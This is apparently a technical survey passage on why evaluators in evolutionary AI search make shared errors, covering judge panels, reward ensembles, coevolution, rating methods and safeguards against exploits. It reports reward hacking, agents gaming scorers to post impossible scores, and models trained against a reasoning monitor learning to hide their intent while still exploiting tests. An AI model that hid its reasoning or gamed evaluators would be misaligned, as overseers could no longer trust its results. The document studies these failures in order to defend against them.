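When the evaluators' errors are independent, the veto lets through only one exploit in a thousand. When the errors are shared, it lets through one in 20, barely fewer than a majority vote, and still rejects almost a fifth of the good agents. A veto is therefore worth using mainly when the evaluators are diverse and an accepted exploit would do much more harm than a lost improvement. Rejecting good agents matters less in an evolutionary search that can easily produce another one than in a search that rarely finds an improvement.

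### Ensembles of reward models

Two groups tested these rules on reward models in 2023. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. They trained groups of five small reward models on its preferences, using the same data but different random seeds. In some experiments they reversed a quarter of the preferences, because human raters often disagree. They then optimized a language model's answers by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which here generated up to 12,500 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest score.

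All the ensemble rules improved on a single reward model in best-of-n sampling, by up to about 30 percent with clean preferences and 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy preferences, though, true quality began to fall as optimization against the mean continued. This did not happen with the minimum or with a mean that included a penalty for disagreement among the models. In reinforcement learning, these two rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance.

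Coste and colleagues also measured how much the reward models disagreed during reinforcement learning. With noisy preferences, the variance of the models' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the reward was their mean, but only about 20 percent with the penalty. This is direct evidence that optimization favors answers that some members of an ensemble overrate, and that the penalty can reduce this effect. The measurement cannot detect errors that all members share, because those produce no disagreement.

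Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such errors using human preference data. They trained a model on general text five times with different random seeds, then turned each result into five reward models. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. Once a language model had optimized its output for one of them, the others disagreed with it more, especially those from a different initial training run.

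Ensembles of reward models from different initial training runs performed better. In one summarization test with best-of-n sampling, the summaries these ensembles selected beat the original model's 90 percent of the time, compared with 87.3 percent for ensembles that shared their initial training and 85.3 percent for single reward models. Differences between the combining rules were small, and the mean usually performed at or near the top. Eisenstein and colleagues had to anchor the scores before using the median or minimum, because a reward model trained on comparisons learns only which answer is better, so each may place its zero at a different point.

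Even in the more diverse ensembles, the members shared flaws. When the ensemble rewarded helpfulness, the share of answers written as lists rose to roughly 50 percent, compared with about 8 percent in the preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Reinforcement learning sometimes lowered quality as measured by a larger reward model, though this happened least often with the more diverse ensembles.

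The two papers reach different conclusions about how far ensembles solve the problem, possibly because their preference data came from different sources. Coste and colleagues trained their small models on preferences from another reward model, which they also used to judge the final results. Human preferences contain tendencies, such as a slight liking for longer summaries, that every reward model can learn and exaggerate.

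Later work has tried to reduce the memory and computing that ensembles require, a problem raised in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024). *UMM-RM* (2025) describes versions that give one shared network several output layers, add a small set of separate weights for each member, or average the members' weights into a single model. Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest a drawback, since members that share more of their training also share more errors.

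All of this evidence comes from optimizing one model. Best-of-n sampling resembles a single round of selection with a very large population, but the winning answer has no descendants. An error shared by the whole ensemble could build up through copying over many rounds, but these experiments couldn't test that.

### Mistakes that language models share

Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a second set with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more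 accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where they knew it, underlying architecture.

Some of these shared mistakes may be errors in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models in its sample got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test. When an evaluator disagrees with every capable model, it is therefore worth checking the evaluator before concluding that the models are wrong.

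Mistakes that models share can distort the grades they give each other. Kim and colleagues used a strong model's answers as the answer key and found that it overrated weaker models, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong whenever it had made a mistake. If several judges share a mistake, a panel will also penalise an agent for learning the right answer, so correlated errors can hold back real improvements as well as reward false ones.

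In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judges grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. Models whose mistakes were more like a judge's received higher scores from that judge, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, since capable judges resemble capable models. After adjusting for the graded model's accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate.

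When every agent in a population uses the same fixed model, this preference adds a similar amount to every score and mostly cancels out when agents are compared. It matters more if the models' weights change, or if the search can choose among several models, as it did with McAndrews's pipelines. Selection could then favour agents that are similar to the judge. Goel and colleagues studied existing models and did not test whether selection has this effect.

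### Panels of judges

Researchers have applied the formula for the equivalent number to panels of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check automatically written product labels. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared open-weight models (which anyone can download) with leading commercial ones at choosing the better of two responses.

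| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: seven model families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| The same study: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| The same study: six commercial models and five open-weight ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

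Using judges from different companies added surprisingly little diversity. In SynthAVE's panel, the average correlation between judges was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. But Kohli found almost no difference between the two, and the three most similar pairs each combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

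Some of the correlation Kohli found between judges may come from ambiguous questions, where a judge can have good reason to disagree with most people. On questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, only slightly more than on the full set. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, assuming the people are interchangeable.

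The equivalent number measures only how independent the judges are, so a panel with a higher number can be less accurate. On one dataset, Hossain and colleagues' three commercial judges were right 92 percent of the time on average, and their majority was right 93.3 percent of the time. Adding weaker judges produced the most independent panel, but its majority was right only 91.5 percent of the time. On a second dataset, where the commercial judges were less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the three commercial judges. A few accurate judges may be the better choice for ranking ordinary answers. Weaker judges that fail differently could still help to catch exploits, since the errors of commercial and open-weight judges had an average correlation of only 0.07.

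Kohli's best single judge matched or beat the whole panel on every dataset. On one, it was right 84.2 percent of the time, compared with 77.7 percent for the panel. The winner's curse exaggerates the best judge's lead, but with 1,000 questions it can't explain a gap that large. In practice, though, a developer needs trusted answers to find out which judge is best. Verga and colleagues (2024) had reported good results for panels, but according to Kohli they compared panels with the average judge. That is the relevant comparison for a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. Kohli's result isn't universal, since SynthAVE's panel beat all its members.

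More complicated ways of combining votes helped little. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's pattern of mistakes. At best, these methods closed 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose among majority voting, a three-quarters majority and two rules that discount related judges. It chose majority voting on all eight new datasets.

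Correlated votes can also make an acceptance rule unreliable. If ten judges compare two agents on 100 questions, a developer might treat the result as 1,000 independent votes. On one group of questions, Hossain and colleagues found that counting every vote as independent gave a statistically significant result in 79 percent of samples, compared with 52 percent when they counted each question once. The responses they compared did differ in quality, so the extra results weren't false alarms, but they would be if the two agents were equally good. At this panel's average correlation, treating votes as independent would raise a test's false-alarm rate from the intended 5 percent to about 25 percent.

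None of these panels guided an evolutionary search. The studies also measured errors across questions, whereas selection depends on errors across agents. A judge's mistakes on single questions may average out over an agent's whole test, as they largely did in Mishler's experiment, or they may all favour the same agents. A developer can check this by having the panel score several agents of known quality and computing the correlation between the judges' errors in the agents' overall scores.

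### Selection without a total score

A system can also keep the results of separate tests apart and never add them up. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector introduced in 2012 for evolving programs, chooses each parent as follows:

1. It puts the test cases in a random order.
2. It keeps only the agents with the best score on the first case.
3. Among those, it keeps the ones with the best score on the second case, and so on.
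4. It stops when one agent is left. If several remain after the last case, it picks one at random.

Lexicase selection changes the order of the cases for every parent it picks, so an agent that excels on a few cases can have descendants even if its average is poor. This protects specialists, and later changes may combine their abilities. It also limits an exploit that works on only one case. Suppose a search for faster programs uses ten tasks. A legitimate program is 1.5 times as fast as the original on every task. Another program uses a timing flaw to appear 100 times as fast on one task and is no faster on the rest. The second program's average speed-up is 10.9, so selection by the mean strongly favours it. Lexicase selection picks it only when the flawed task comes first, which happens a tenth of the time. Its copies share that tenth, so the lineage can't take over while legitimate programs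 stay ahead on the other nine tasks.

An exploit that works on every task has the opposite effect, because an agent that is strictly best on every test case becomes the parent every time. Its descendants fill the population in a single round, whereas two-way tournaments would need about nine rounds in a population of 100. Separating the scores does not protect against the exploit if the same flawed grader produced all of them, as with the answer parser that rejected correct mathematics answers.

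GEPA, the prompt optimizer, applies a related idea when it picks parents from its pool. It records which programs have the highest score so far on each task in the selection set, excludes programs that others make redundant, and picks a parent at random from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of tasks on which that program is among the best. A program that alone succeeds on one hard task can therefore survive and have descendants. So can an exploit that works on one task, though it will seldom be chosen while other programs lead on many tasks. GEPA still chooses its final program by average score over the whole selection set, so scoring tasks separately doesn't prevent the overstated gains that Hu and Tang measured.

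The main objection to both methods is that a score on one task is much noisier than an average over many. Suppose one agent is truly 1 point better than another on each of 50 tasks, and every score has a noise of 5 points. The better agent has the higher average 84 percent of the time, but it scores higher on any single task only 56 percent of the time. When scores are finely graded, the first task usually decides a lexicase choice. Selecting many parents partly compensates, because different tasks come first in different selections, but the better agent still gets only about 56 percent of the copies, so the population improves slowly.

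Noise can also create false specialists, like the apparent winners on each task in Zeng and colleagues' simulation of identical skills. GEPA's records could contain many such lucky successes, and some of the search would go to programs with no special ability. Repeated scoring reduces this problem but takes more computing. A variant called epsilon-lexicase selection treats scores within a small margin as ties, so small random differences count less and more tasks contribute to each choice.

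Lexicase selection and GEPA operate on populations, unlike the reward-model ensembles and judge panels. But researchers have mainly tested whether these methods find better solutions, not whether fewer exploits survive. A developer could test the survival of exploits by running the same evolutionary search with repeated scores from one judge, with a diverse panel, and with separate task scores. Each version would get the same computing budget, and an evaluator that none of the searches had used would score the winners.

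## Opponents and evaluators that change with the agents

Even a varied panel of evaluators usually stays the same while the agents change. Developers build an evaluator for the behaviour they expect, and selection then moves the agents away from that behaviour, which can make the evaluator less accurate.

Suppose a reward model was trained on answers of 50 to 200 words, where every extra 10 words made an answer 1 point better on average. If extra length stops helping at 200 words but the reward model keeps adding points at the same rate, it scores the first generation correctly but later gives a 600-word answer 40 points too many. Wang, Tian and colleagues describe this shift towards unfamiliar outputs.

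Even an evaluator that never makes a mistake can also become less useful as the agents improve. A pass-or-fail test that half of the agents pass distinguishes between two randomly chosen agents half the time. If 95 percent of them pass, it does so less than 10 percent of the time, which leaves little basis for selection. Some developers therefore let the evaluator change during the run.

### Opponents as evaluators

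In a competitive game, an agent's score depends on its results against opponents, which can be fixed scripted programs or other agents in training. *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag* gives two arguments for using other agents. The developer doesn't need an expert player to evolve one, and the agents can't overfit to an expert that always plays the same way. Nolfi and Pagliuca add that improving opponents can make the task harder at a suitable pace without anyone designing the steps.

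Petrenko, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Sample Factory*, compared the two kinds of opponent in duels in the shooting game Doom. They used population-based training on two populations of eight neural networks. One population played against the game's own hand-written bots, while the agents in the other played each other. The best agent from each population then met in 100 matches. The agent that had trained against other agents won 78, lost 3 and tied 19.

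The losing agent had done very well under its own evaluator. The final agents in its population beat the hardest bots in every match, by an average of 34.7 kills to 3.6. Petrenko and colleagues could no longer distinguish the agents in that population by wins, so they selected them by number of kills instead. They concluded that the losing agent had overfitted to a single type of opponent.

Both sides trained as populations, so the result is about the choice of opponents and doesn't show that a population beats a single learner. The match also resembled the winner's training more than the loser's, since only the winner had practised against neural networks. Testing both agents against opponents new to both would have been fairer.

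Agents that train against each other can still have serious weaknesses. In 2020, Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries only to beat one particular agent, and they succeeded with as little as 3 percent of the training steps the agent had taken. Some adversaries won by falling over and curling into a ball, which would be a poor strategy against most players. Training the agent further against one adversary protected it from that adversary but not from a new one.

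In *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, Czempin and Gleave (2022) trained an agent against many adversaries at once. The agent and its opponents took turns learning, and the opponents differed only in their random starting weights. In the game Laser Tag, new adversaries needed fewer than 15 million steps on average to beat agents trained by self-play (against a learning copy of themselves). They needed almost twice as many to beat agents trained against 80 opponents.

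The protection was incomplete, because adversaries that kept training eventually beat the agents from the larger populations. Against the self-play agents, the adversaries' results got worse on average as they kept training. Training with 80 opponents also takes 81 times as much computing as training the agent alone, and Czempin and Gleave didn't give self-play the same budget. In their other game, Simple Push, the benefit was clearer, and two opponents worked about as well as 16.

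### When one rating misleads

To rank agents by their games, a system usually turns the results into one number per agent. The best-known method is Elo, which comes from chess and predicts results from the difference between two ratings:

**chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))**

In the Elo rating system, a player with a 100-point lead has a predicted 64 percent chance of winning. The formula assumes that skill is transitive, so that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A usually beats C. In rock-paper-scissors, all three choices get the same rating, and Elo predicts a 50 percent chance for every match, including paper against rock.

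*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) examined a real cycle among three Go programs. Two were versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo, one with a value network and one with a policy network, and the third was Zen. The table gives the first program's chance of winning each match, with ratings fitted to the results of eight programs.

| Match | Actual result | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
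|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo ratings give the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The policy version has the highest rating, so a system that selects by rating would copy it, even though the value version usually beats it.

When agents beat one another in a cycle, their ratings also depend on which opponents they meet. Suppose A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A. The population has 20 copies of A, 20 of B and 60 of C. If a match between two copies of the same agent counts as half a win, A's win rate against the population is 30 percent, B's is 70 percent and C's is 50 percent. B is no better than the others, but it has the highest win rate because C, the agent it beats, is the most common. Balduzzi and colleagues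 warn that copies of a beaten agent can inflate the winner's Elo rating in the same way. This is a particular problem for population-based training because it makes many copies of agents. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that, in games with cycles, long-run ratings depend on how often each pair plays.

The multidimensional version of Elo in the table gives each agent two extra numbers, x and y, to describe its place in a cycle. It then adds a term to the difference between the ratings of A and B:

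**cycle term = x(A) × y(B) − y(A) × x(B)**

This term changes sign when A and B swap places, so it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. It improves the predictions, but *Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) points out that it doesn't identify the best agent.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging to address this. The method finds a mix of agents that no single agent can beat on average, choosing the most even mix if there are several, and rates each agent by its average result against that mix. In the example with A, B and C, the mix is one third of each, and all three get the same rating. Adding copies of C splits C's third among the copies and leaves the ratings unchanged.

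For the Go programs, a rough calculation from the win rates (the published method uses the logarithm of the odds) gives 62.5 percent to the value version, 25 percent to Zen and 12.5 percent to the policy version, which has the highest Elo rating. All three still tie in the ratings this method produces, so a system that followed it would keep all three instead of looking for a single winner.

Nash averaging can be unstable when results are noisy. In one of the paper's examples, a tiny change in the results moves the mix from an even split between two agents to a single agent. Nash averaging also depends on which agents are in the population, so it won't reveal a weakness that every agent shares.

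How much these corrections matter depends on the game. Yin, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *AI in Human-computer Gaming*, write that most games combine transitive and cyclic parts. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) reports that players of StarCraft II and Dota 2 run into cycles, but that transitivity still seems to hold for many players. Elo may therefore separate weak agents from strong ones well enough but fail among the strongest, where a small cyclic advantage can outweigh the remaining difference in skill.

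### Tests and judges that evolve

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) applied the idea of an improving opponent to a problem that isn't a game. Hillis evolved sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of steps that each compare two numbers and swap them if they are in the wrong order. He wanted a network that could sort any 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible. When he tested the networks on ordinary lists, they soon sorted almost all of them, and the search got stuck.

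Hillis then evolved the test lists as well. *Co-evolutionary search in asymmetric spaces* explains that in such systems, a solution scores in proportion to the tests it solves, and a test in proportion to the solutions that fail it. Lists that exposed a weakness therefore had more descendants, and a network could no longer do well by sorting only the easy ones. The best network found this way needed only one more comparison than the best one known.

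Hillis's system kept the same standard of correctness as its tests changed. A list is either in order or not, so no network could earn credit for sorting badly. A language model that writes tests can get the expected answer wrong, so the standard of correctness can change along with the tests.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this in a system called CURE. It trains the weights of a single model to write both programs and tests:

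1. For each task, the model writes several programs and several tests.
2. The system runs every program on the new tests and on trusted tests that came with the task.
3. A program's reward is the number of trusted tests it passes, and it counts as correct only if it passes them all.
4. If every correct program passes a new test, the test's reward is the number of incorrect programs that fail it. If any correct program fails the test, the test loses a point for every incorrect program that passes.

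The reward for tests comes from a short calculation. Let a be the fraction of new tests that are right, b the chance that an incorrect program passes a right test, and c the chance that it passes a wrong one. A correct program passes all the right tests and none of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is a. An incorrect program's pass rate is ab + (1 − a)c. The correct program's lead is the difference:

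**lead = a(1 − b) − (1 − a)c**

If 70 percent of the tests are right, and incorrect programs pass 40 percent of the right tests and 20 percent of the wrong ones, then a correct program passes 70 percent of all the tests and an incorrect one passes 34 percent, a lead of 36 percentage points. As long as this lead is positive, enough tests will pick out the correct program, even though many of them are wrong.

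CURE improved the programming accuracy of Qwen2.5 models by 5.3 percent, and by 9.0 percent when the model wrote 16 programs and used its own tests to choose one. Wang, Yang and colleagues stress that training needs no correct programs as examples. But it does need the trusted tests, so the results don't show that a programmer and a tester can improve each other without outside information.

*RM -RF* (2026) describes UTRL, in which one model learns to write tests that expose bugs in the other's code while the other learns to pass them. A small Qwen model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1. Researchers have also trained models to grade their own answers. These systems train one or two models rather than selecting among many, so they provide only indirect evidence about evolving populations.

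### Tests that are too easy or too hard

A test that every agent fails is as useless for selection as one that every agent passes. Yet under Hillis's scoring rule, a test scores highest when every agent fails it. If the tests become too hard for all the agents, the agents all get the same score, selection among them becomes random, and they have no way to catch up. Researchers call this disengagement. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) notes that it is more likely when the problem favours one side.

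One remedy is to reward tests most when they defeat some agents but not all. However, a wide spread of scores isn't enough by itself. *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* (2014) describes an attempt to reward opponents for producing varied scores, which failed because those opponents were seldom very challenging.

Rosin and Belew proposed another remedy in 1997, called competitive fitness sharing. Each opponent is worth one point, which the agents that beat it divide equally. An agent gets a tenth of a point for beating an opponent that nine others also beat, and the whole point if it is the only one to win. This keeps rare abilities in the population. Like lexicase selection, though, it can reward a single lucky win as if it were a rare ability.

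In programming, a test can fail every program just because the test is wrong. CURE's reward removes the incentive to write such tests, because a test that fails a correct program gets no reward. But if a test were rewarded whenever all correct programs passed it, the model would learn to write trivial tests that almost any program could pass.

### Cycling and forgetting

In the population with 60 copies of C, agent B has the highest win rate and spreads. Once B is common, A has the highest win rate, and once A is common, C does. The selected agents beat their current opponents in every round, but the population ends up where it started.

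Rosin and Belew's remedy was a "hall of fame", an archive that stores the best agent of each generation. New agents play these past champions as well as current opponents. Suppose the archive contains equal numbers of A, B and C, and half of all matches are against it. Each type wins half of its archive matches, so B's overall win rate falls from 70 to 60 percent and A's rises from 30 to 40 percent. The cycle slows but doesn't stop, because no type is better overall than the others. The archive helps more in a game that also rewards general skill, because a more skilled agent beats most past champions.

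Agents can also lose abilities in a game without cycles, because selection preserves an ability only while some opponent tests it. If an untested ability has a 5 percent chance of disappearing in each round, it has a 64 percent chance of being gone after 20 rounds. *Adversarial Genetic Programming for Cyber Security* (2020) calls this coevolutionary forgetting and distinguishes it from overspecialisation, where an agent learns to beat only some of its opponents.

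A hall of fame also protects against forgetting, but agents play each past champion less often as the archive grows. After 500 generations, an agent that plays ten archived opponents per round meets each one about once in 50 rounds. According to *Substitution of the Fittest*, later methods try to keep smaller archives of the most useful opponents.

A judge that developers retrain during a run could forget in the same way. Once selection has removed an exploit from the population, new training data will contain few examples of it, and the judge may stop recognising it. Keeping old exploits in the training data would serve the same purpose as an archive of past opponents.

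### Agents and evaluators that share a mistake

An agent and its evaluator can also develop correlated errors, like those that weaken a panel of judges. Suppose a model writes a program to calculate the number of days between two dates, and wrongly counts both the first and the last day. If the same model writes the tests, they will contain the same error, so the program will pass and the mistake will go undetected.

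If only 30 percent of the tests are right, and incorrect programs pass 40 percent of the right tests but 80 percent of the wrong ones, the formula puts the correct program 38 percentage points behind. Adding more tests then makes it more certain that an incorrect program will win.

The remedy is information from outside the loop, such as CURE's trusted tests or new human labels. Wang, Tian and colleagues cite URPO, a system in which rewards generated entirely by the model itself often failed to produce a reliable evaluator, so human preference data was still needed. They also cite work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeated retraining on new human feedback slowed overoptimisation, though each round helped less than the one before. Even with outside information, the date error persists if none of the trusted tests checks the last day.

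Training against a stronger evaluator can also lead a model to hide an exploit. Baker and colleagues, whose work the same survey describes, found that a monitor that read a model's written reasoning was good at catching exploits in programming tasks. When training also rewarded the model for passing the monitor, it learned to keep its intentions out of the reasoning while continuing to exploit the tests. A developer could use such a monitor to detect exploits without including its verdicts in the reward.

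### Measuring progress without a fixed yardstick

When the agents in a population play only each other, their average win rate is 50 percent, counting ties as half a win, whether they are improving, getting worse or going round in a cycle. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) describes agents that got better against their training opponents but worse against validation opponents not used in training. According to the paper, earlier experiments had not shown general long-term progress.

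An evaluator that changes with the agent can still lead to great progress in games. AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself and reached a superhuman level, as Yin and colleagues recount. Researchers could recognise this progress because they could compare the program with human players and earlier programs, which were outside the training loop.

Without such an outside measure, developers can compare champions from different generations. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) discusses two ways to do this. A master tournament counts each champion's wins against all the others. It may rank an agent with 499 wins out of 500 above one with 498, even if the second beats the first. A dominance tournament counts a champion as dominant only if it defeats every previous dominant champion. In the cycle of A, B and C, if A comes first, C can replace it, but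 B can't follow because it loses to A, so the cycle is correctly not counted as continued progress. Both methods measure progress only against the population's own past, so they can miss a weakness that every champion shared.

*A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) therefore also recommends fixed reference opponents. The changing evaluator can then guide selection, while the fixed opponents are used only to check the results. The fixed opponents can be too easy to train against, but they must still distinguish between the agents they measure. The Doom bots no longer did, since agents that beat them every time could still lose badly to other opponents.

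Changing the evaluator also creates extra work, because a system that stores scores has to retest its surviving agents each time. When developers replace an evaluator that is no longer useful, they can score some of the same agents with both the old and the new one to see how much of a change in the results comes from the new evaluator. There is little reason to change the evaluator if it is an exact check and the best scores are still rising, as in some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems.

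## Keeping a wrong score from spreading

Evaluators on a panel can all make the same mistake, and an evaluator that changes during a run can drift along with the agents. A developer may therefore prefer to assume that some scores will be wrong and limit the damage those scores can do. Each safeguard for doing this works against some errors but not others, and most use computing power that could have gone to new agents.

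### A second check before an agent becomes a parent

An agent that exploits the scoring does most of its harm through its descendants, so a second check is most useful after the agent is scored and before it is first used as a parent. Vesper, Ishibashi and colleagues' program-search system, has such a check. After one language-model agent rewrites a program and the evaluator scores it, another agent in a separate session reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring.

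The test problem was to place 26 non-overlapping circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. The best human result is 2.6340, and AlphaEvolve reached 2.6358. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2-Codex and the cheaper GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, wrote the programs, and the cheaper one did all the checking. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each condition twice with a budget of 40 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. In half of the conditions, the agents could also search a database of earlier attempts.

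The check flagged 7.8 percent of the stronger model's programs when the agents had no database and 16.6 percent when they had one. It flagged none of the weaker model's programs. Without the check, the stronger model's highest raw score was above 10 billion. No real packing can score above 2.88, because the circles' total area can't exceed the square's. To compare the conditions, Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3 from the unchecked runs.

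| Model and setup | Best valid score with check | Best valid score without check | Programs per run with check | Programs per run without check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, with database | 2.63110 | 2.63599 | 568 | 742 |
| Stronger, no database | 2.63599 | 2.63599 | 338 | 452 |
| Weaker, with database | 2.61232 | 2.63598 | 87 | 90 |
| Weaker, no database | 2.62721 | 2.63586 | 101 | 110 |

These results don't support the paper's claim that the check improved the search with the stronger model. The best valid score was lower with the check in one comparison and the same in the other. The claim holds only for raw scores, in the sense that a valid packing is worth more than an impossible one.

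The experiment also had little chance of showing an improvement. Three of the four conditions with the stronger model ended at 2.63599, which suggests that they all reached the same packing and could not improve on it. The stronger model reached AlphaEvolve's level after about 4 million tokens, a tenth of the budget, so an exploit that appeared later could ruin the rest of the run without affecting the best valid score. A harder problem, where valid scores keep improving until the end of the run, would be a better test.

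With the stronger model, the check raised the number of tokens per program by about a third, so the same budget produced about a quarter fewer programs. Ishibashi and colleagues say this extra computing is why the weaker model did worse with the check. But the weaker model produced only 3 to 8 percent fewer programs with the check, and each condition had only two runs, so chance is a more likely explanation.

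The difference in flagged programs between the two models is too large to be due to chance. The weaker model wrote about 376 checked programs, and at a rate of 7.8 percent, the check would have flagged about 29 of them. Its unchecked runs also contained no impossible scores. But this comparison covers only two models on one problem, and Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how often the check missed an exploit or flagged a legitimate program.

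A single missed exploit can spoil a run. The condition with the most flagged programs had 92 per run. If the check catches each of 92 exploits independently with 99 percent probability, there is a 60 percent chance that at least one gets through. A simple limit in the evaluator, such as rejecting any score above 2.88, adds almost no overhead and always catches the most extreme cases. It can't catch an exploit that produces a believable score of 2.64, so the two checks work best together.

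### Islands delay an exploit

Vesper also divides its programs among five islands that hold up to five each. About 70 percent of the time, it picks the parent from the top 20 percent of an island's programs, which is just the best one when the island has five. A program that gets the highest score through an exploit would therefore become the parent of about seven of the next ten programs on its island. If these children keep the exploit, they can fill all five places.

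The islands form a ring, and after every 50 completed programs, the system copies the top tenth of each island to its neighbours. An exploit that is best on its island reaches two other islands at the first migration and the last two at the second. Separating the islands therefore delays its spread by at most 100 programs. If copies moved in only one direction, the delay would be at most 200. The stronger model's runs produced between 338 and 742 programs on average, so an exploit that appears early can reach every island well before the run ends.

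Honest improvements have to wait just as long, which is the main cost of islands. Less frequent migration would lengthen both delays.

Islands stop random errors more reliably than exploits, provided that the receiving island scores each migrant again. A program with a lucky score then gets an ordinary one and has to compete with that. Stopping exploits in the same way would require a different evaluator on each island, so that a program that exploits one evaluator gains nothing from it on the next island. The developer would then have no single ranking across islands.

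The delay also gives the developer time to notice the exploit while other islands are still free of it. One island could export programs but never import any, so that no migrant could displace its lineage. This protects only against exploits that arise elsewhere, since the isolated island can still produce its own.

A shared database can undermine the barrier between islands. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that Vesper's agents can use the database to study the changes behind rapid score increases on other islands. An undetected exploit would look like such an increase. The stronger model had a higher rate of flagged programs with the database, which is consistent with exploits spreading this way, but two runs per condition can't establish the cause.

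### Scoring stored agents again

Re-scoring makes it easier to replace a lucky agent in a program database. Suppose a stored agent with a true quality of 50 points got a score of 62, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. A newcomer with a true quality of 53 has only a 4 percent chance of beating that with a single score. If the system scores both agents until each has 16 results, counting the original 62, and compares the averages, the newcomer wins about 90 percent of the time.

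Scoring every newcomer 16 times would be wasteful, because most of them are clearly worse than the agent they challenge. Justesen, Risi and Mouret (2019), in *MAP-Elites for Noisy Domains by Adaptive Sampling*, proposed a way to spend the scorings where they matter. Their method applies to MAP-Elites archives, which keep the best agent in each cell:

1. The system scores the newcomer once and finds its cell. If the cell is empty, the newcomer takes it.
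2. If the newcomer's average is below that of the stored agent, the system scores the stored agent once more. It discards the newcomer if it is still behind.
3. If the newcomer is ahead but has had fewer scorings, the system scores it again and repeats the comparison.
4. The newcomer takes the cell only if it is ahead after at least as many scorings as the stored agent has had.

A stored agent that survives many challenges therefore collects many scores, and its average gets steadily more accurate.

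Justesen and colleagues compared the method with scoring every agent 1, 10 or 100 times, and the results were mixed. The method found the best collection of solutions on a mathematical test function with noisy scores. When the features that assign solutions to cells were also noisy, scoring each agent 100 times seemed to work best. On a simulated two-legged walker, scoring each agent 10 times worked best, followed by the new method. They ran the walker experiment only once and the others three times each.

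Scoring an agent again can also show that it belongs in a different cell, and moving it would leave its old cell empty. Justesen and colleagues therefore kept up to ten agents per cell, so that the second-best could take over. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) describes a method that also stores several agents per cell but lets new agents replace them even if the new agents score lower. This prevents an agent with a lucky score from staying forever, but a good agent may also be replaced.

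Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Extract-QD Framework*, point out that Justesen and colleagues' method is hard to run in parallel because each scoring depends on earlier results. Their own system reserves a fixed quarter of its scorings for agents already in the archive. In a round of 128, it scores 96 new agents and takes 32 stored ones out of the archive to score again, mostly those ranked near the top of their cells. Each stored agent keeps all its results, but those taken out must compete for a place in the archive under the same rules as the new agents. Flageat and colleagues report that their system matched or beat the best earlier method on every standard task they tried.

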